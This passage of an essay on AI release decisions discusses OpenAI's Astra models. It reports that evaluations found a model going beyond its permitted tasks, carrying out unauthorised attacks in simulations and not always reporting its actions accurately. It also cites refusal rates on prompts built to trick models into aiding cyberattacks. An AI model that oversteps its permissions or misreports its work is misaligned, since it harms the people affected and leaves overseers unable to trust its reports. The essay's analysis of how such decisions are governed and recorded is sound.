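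The decision to release Astra left even more to judgement. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its announcement gave no refusal rate or level of residual risk that would have ruled out release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 6 in 10 chance of getting at least one answer, though other filters and monitoring should lower that chance.

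The choice of test mattered too, and someone had to decide how much weight to give each result. When OpenAI tempted the models with off-limits targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations.

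### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond the task it was permitted to do, and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

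This is stronger evidence of restraint than the first Astra release, because the company gave up a planned launch instead of delaying and restricting it. It is weaker evidence for thresholds that companies publish in advance. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name the evaluations. These accounts also don't mention a pass mark. OpenAI may have set one privately before the tests, or its staff may have decided after seeing the results that they were not good enough.

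Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. Suppose that in 100 tasks, the old model finishes 60 and takes an unauthorised action in one, while the new model finishes 80 and takes an unauthorised action in four. Tests can establish all four figures, but whether 20 more finished tasks are worth three more unauthorised actions depends on what those actions might damage and who would suffer.

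### Keeping the judgement visible

An organisation can make such decisions easier to examine by recording four things: its reasons, who decided, how the result changes under other assumptions, and when it will look again. An entry for an invented AI model might read:

> We estimate that this model will add 0.6 expected deaths a year, against our limit of 1. If twice as many groups attempt an attack as we assume, it will add 1.2. Maria Lund, the chief risk officer, approved the release because she considers the higher number of groups unlikely. The board's safety committee will review the decision on 1 June, or sooner if new evidence suggests there are more groups.

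A critic could dispute the number of groups, the limit, or Lund's decision to proceed even though a plausible assumption puts the model over the limit. If the company had published only "0.6, below the limit of 1", the critic would not know about that decision.

Reasons matter most when an organisation changes a limit. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the rationale for each, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment. For example, Anthropic explained its February rewrite, so readers can look up the RAND report and judge whether the security requirement was really impossible to meet. They have no such explanation to check for the missing cyber category.

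Companies can easily say who makes the decision, but they sometimes avoid doing so. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy listed three councils with responsibility for safety, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's policy is clearer. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and may act without the group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. If a release goes badly, people can at least find out whether the leaders ignored advice.

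Saltelli advises varying the uncertain assumptions together when testing sensitivity. A company should identify any plausible set of assumptions that would reverse the decision, but it need not publish every combination. Some details could help attackers, so an outside reviewer could check those in private.

These records can become a formality, and a skilled writer can produce a plausible rationale for a decision made for other reasons. Publishing the limit and its main assumptions before testing begins makes this harder, because the company cannot then choose them to suit the result. The company could also agree to change the limit only at scheduled reviews, and to apply each change only to models it has not yet tested. An emergency might justify an exception, but the company would have to explain it while people could still see which model was waiting for release.
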